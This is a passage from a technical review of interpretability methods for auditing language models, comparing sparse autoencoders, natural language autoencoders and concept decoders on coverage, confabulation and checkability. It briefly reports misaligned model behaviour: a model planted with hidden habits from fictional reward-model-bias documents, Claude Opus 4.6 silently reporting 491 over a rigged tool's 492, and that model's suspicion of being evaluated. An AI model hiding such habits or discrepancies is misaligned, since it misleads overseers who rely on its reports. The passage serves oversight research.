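The SAE failed because its dictionary lacked the relevant concept, so the result doesn't show that sparse lists are always inadequate for audits. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues on the same model, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the fictional documents. The concept rarely appears in general text, so an SAE trained on such text is unlikely to learn a direction for it. An auditor can add the right documents to the training data only if they already suspect what is wrong.

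Another advantage of the NLA was that its verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from the documents. This is useful in an audit, but makes it harder to tell whether a mention of the study came from the activation or from the verbaliser's weights.

The experiment did not include a PCD. A PCD's dictionary would probably have had the same gap as the SAE's, and its decoder would also have started as a copy of the misaligned model. The decoder might have inferred reward-model bias from a concept for chocolate in recipes. A person checking the concept list would then have found no support for a true and important claim, and could have dismissed it as confabulation. Checking answers against a limited dictionary carries the risk of this kind of error.

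The NLA's success also had limits. An NLA trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models. When agents could search the pretraining data alone, they often found the fictional study almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help. Nor did the NLA significantly increase the number of habits the agents discovered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change seems reasonable, since the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it matters when comparing these results with older ones.

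*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) also found problems with coverage when it compared an SAE, an Activation Oracle and a training-free agent. The agent searches a database of 26 million activations stored with their surrounding text, forms a hypothesis about what an activation represents, removes the corresponding direction and searches again. Each method had to name the five main concepts in the average activation of a passage. The agent covered 1.9 times as much of the content as the SAE and 1.6 times as much as the oracle. The SAE's descriptions were often vague, and the oracle repeated itself: 24% of its concepts on one dataset and 31% on the other restated an earlier one.

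The agent also had a coverage gap, doing poorly on Congressional bills until Balasubramanian and Feizi added some legal documents to the database. This didn't require retraining anything, whereas extending an SAE means training it again. The scoring rewarded concepts present in the passage, so it favoured methods that recover the topic of the text. The comparison didn't include an NLA or a PCD.

### Confabulation and private codes

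Free-text explanations can include specific details that are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more accurate than claims about details, and that false details usually stayed on theme. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. The researchers expected training to reduce such errors, because deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the error rate stayed roughly flat.

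In reruns on three open models, Lek and colleagues found that an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with reconstruction quality over training, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. This shows that better reconstruction doesn't prevent confabulation, but not that it causes it, since both quantities changed steadily as training progressed. For example, a judge using explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B picked the true continuation of the text out of ten options 98% of the time, yet 92.6% of the claims in those explanations were unsupported or false.

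*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that shows even more clearly that an NLA can reconstruct activations well without explaining them accurately. One NLA had a normal warm start, while another started from deliberately implausible explanations. They reached nearly the same FVE (0.70 and 0.68), but a judge considered 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the other's. The normal NLA had started at 21% before reinforcement learning, so its claims became less plausible as its reconstructions improved.

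Dingeto tested whether reconstruction depends on individual claims by changing one claim in an explanation to a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Of 1,517 specific claims in the Qwen NLA's explanations, the reconstruction depended noticeably on about 2%. Dingeto describes this as a lower bound, because the reconstruction responds weakly even to information that the activation does contain. In a related control, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true figure would be nearer 8%. Paraphrasing the explanation did little harm to the reconstruction, but removing the content words made it much worse, which suggests that it depends mostly on the general meaning.

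Dingeto also trained small NLAs on synthetic stories and marketplaces, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction relied on. For example, if the verbaliser wrote "red" whenever the object was a lamp, the reconstructor could learn to recover the lamp, but a person would read a false claim about colour. This is the same problem as leakage in a concept list, except that the label is a word in a sentence.

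Dingeto detected the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had not trained alongside the verbaliser. The share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23% in the coded parts of the text. There was no similar drop for true claims, so the second reconstructor wasn't simply worse.

Larger NLAs show less sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. When Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors of two released NLAs, the explanations from Qwen worked just as well, while the ones from Gemma worked less well in some tests. Most confabulation in released NLAs therefore probably consists of false details that the reconstruction mostly doesn't need, rather than a private code.

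Bazzani and Mossing reduced it by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones during 50 extra training steps, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. They also found that long training can remove useful information. After the first 100 steps, the explanations less often mentioned the method behind a maths answer or gave clues to a book's historical period, even though reconstruction kept improving.

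Lek and colleagues changed what the reconstructor has to predict. With unit-length activations, the smallest achievable error for a given explanation is $2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$, where $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose the activation could be any of four directions: left, right, up or down. An explanation that rules out up and down is informative, but left and right average to zero, so the error stays at 2 and the explanation gets no reward. Their Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. The same explanation now helps, because the noisy copy may leave only right and up as likely candidates, and ruling out up then leaves right. In three models, this limited the growth of confabulation while keeping most of the gain in useful information, though it still doesn't directly reward truth.

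### Why reconstruction can't fix the meaning of words

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee a readable explanation. Let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as swapping "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they appear. Apply it to everything the verbaliser writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading. The new pair rebuilds exactly the same activations as the old one:

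$$(\mathrm{AR} \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ \mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR} \circ \mathrm{AV} .$$

Every reconstruction score is therefore unchanged, but a person who reads the new explanations will believe that trademark disputes are about copyright.

The proof doesn't show that training will produce such a pair. An NLA's warm start teaches it ordinary English, and a wholesale swap would incur a large penalty for moving away from that start. But these parts of the training, not the reconstruction score, keep the words close to their usual meanings.

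Denamganaï also measured how much the explanations help a reader separate true accounts from false ones. For 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two claims changed. A judge then chose among them using only the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation. If $A$ is the share of false accounts that rank below the true one, and $F$ is the same share when the explanation comes from a different conversation, the gain is

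$$\frac{A - F}{1 - F} .$$

For Qwen, $A$ was 0.615 and $F$ was 0.563, a gain of 12%.

| What the judge read | Gain, Qwen | Gain, Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The transcript | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| The NLA's explanation | 12% | 26% |
| An Activation Oracle's description | not tested | 19% |

Both models' results use the same transcript score. The explanations were much better at identifying the conversation. When the false options were accounts of other conversations, the judge scored 0.857 using Qwen's explanations, where chance is about 0.5. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument that text can contain enough information to identify an activation without describing it correctly.

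These low gains aren't entirely due to the text. A linear probe on the same activation gained only 17%, and only 5% with a reworded version of the true account, so much of the detail may not have been readily available at that token. The oracle also received only a generic request to describe the text, and was applied to a layer it had not been trained on.

In another test, the judge had to decide whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, a question about behaviour that can't be answered from the transcript alone. A probe could find the information in the activation, but readers of the NLA's text recovered little of it. Bazzani and Mossing report a similar result from the CHIVE benchmark, where NLAs and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

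### Relabelling a concept list

Denamganaï's argument applies even more easily to a PCD. Swapping labels changes neither its training loss nor its answers, and no part of the system has to adapt to the swap. In an NLA, the reconstructor would have to adapt.

But researchers check the labels separately, by testing whether they predict where the concepts are active. In the earlier example, the label "handbags" scored 0.85 on the words "her new handbag and shoes". If the label were "adjectives", a simulator might predict activity only at "new", and the score would fall to −0.34. Swapping many labels would therefore sharply lower the auto-interp scores without changing the training loss.

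This test is possible because a concept is a fixed function that anyone can run on new text. Researchers can test 32,768 labels once and reuse the results in every later audit. An NLA writes new sentences for each activation, so each specific claim needs its own check.

Label testing gives concept lists a limited advantage, because it rules out gross errors in the list but doesn't show that the answer is correct. Šekrst and Geld note that the test can't distinguish a label that captures what a direction represents from one that captures something correlated with it, and that the latter may fail on different data. The test also misses leakage and any details the decoder invents.

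Researchers can test recurring claims in free text in a similar way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested statements that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated. These statements became more common when the researchers steered the model towards that suspicion, and tended to become less common when the prompts were more realistic. Such tests support the general theme, much as an auto-interp score supports a label, but they can't verify a detail that appears only once.

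### The three designs side by side

| | Concept list (PCD) | Written text (NLA) | No bottleneck (LatentQA, Activation Oracles) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What limits the information | 16 concepts per token from a fixed dictionary | Fewer than 500 tokens of English per activation | Only the activation and the reader's ability |
| What a person can check | Labels on new text; answers against the list | Claims against the input and neighbouring tokens; effects of edited text | Answers, through repeated questions and controls |
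| Typical error | A missing concept, a misleading label or a guess by the decoder | A false detail on the right theme | A confident guess prompted by the question |
| Coverage | Concepts common and useful enough in training to get a direction | Whatever English can express and helps rebuild the activation | Whatever training taught the reader to report |
| Main cost | Labelling the dictionary; reading many labels | Training two models with reinforcement learning; about 500 tokens per activation | Finetuning one model; choosing good questions |

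NLAs need much more compute than PCDs. Reinforcement learning for the NLA of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. A PCD's encoder needs one matrix multiplication per token. For a 50-token message, an NLA would produce up to 25,000 tokens of text and a PCD's labels can run to about 16,000 words, so neither is quick for a person to read in full. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

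Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce this overhead by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and explaining the average. This worked well for information spread over a passage, such as signs that a model had invented a result, but badly for a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of the reply. A PCD keeps a separate concept list for each token, so it doesn't dilute a brief signal by averaging.

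### Combining text with concepts

Free text is good at suggesting hypotheses, which concepts are better suited to testing. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to calculate a sum with a tool that experimenters had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced which SAE concepts contributed to the model's answer. Concepts for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool call and outweighed a concept for the tool's 92.

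Checking every sentence of an NLA against the active SAE concepts would be less effective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between the two, but the concepts were often broader than the claims. Suppose a concept for Korean history is active in 95% of cases where a specific claim about a Korean king is true, and in 90% of cases where the claim is false but on theme. Finding the concept active raises the odds that the claim is true by a factor of only $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.06$. The check could catch off-theme claims, but most confabulated details would pass. A missing concept isn't strong evidence against a claim either, as the reward-model audit illustrates.

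A probe for the exact claim is a better test, if the activation stores the information in a form a probe can read. Dingeto's proposed method, RECAP, trains the subject model to keep chosen facts readable by a probe. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, a newly trained probe could rank true claims in an explanation above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP, where 0.5 is chance. When an adversary edited the text to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still reached 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51. However, someone has to choose the facts in advance and retrain the subject model, so RECAP can't uncover a concept that nobody thought of.

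As of December 2026, no published test appears to compare a PCD, an NLA and an Activation Oracle on the same model and questions. Denamganaï's method would suit such a test, because the judge can read any text in place of the NLA's explanation. One version could give the judge the labels of a PCD's active concepts, and another could give it the decoder's answer. If the judge told true accounts from false ones better with the labels, the decoder would be losing or distorting information from the concept list. If the judge did better with the answer, the decoder would be using information that the labels don't convey. All three methods should receive the same tokens, since a PCD normally reads a whole message while Denamganaï's NLAs read only one activation.
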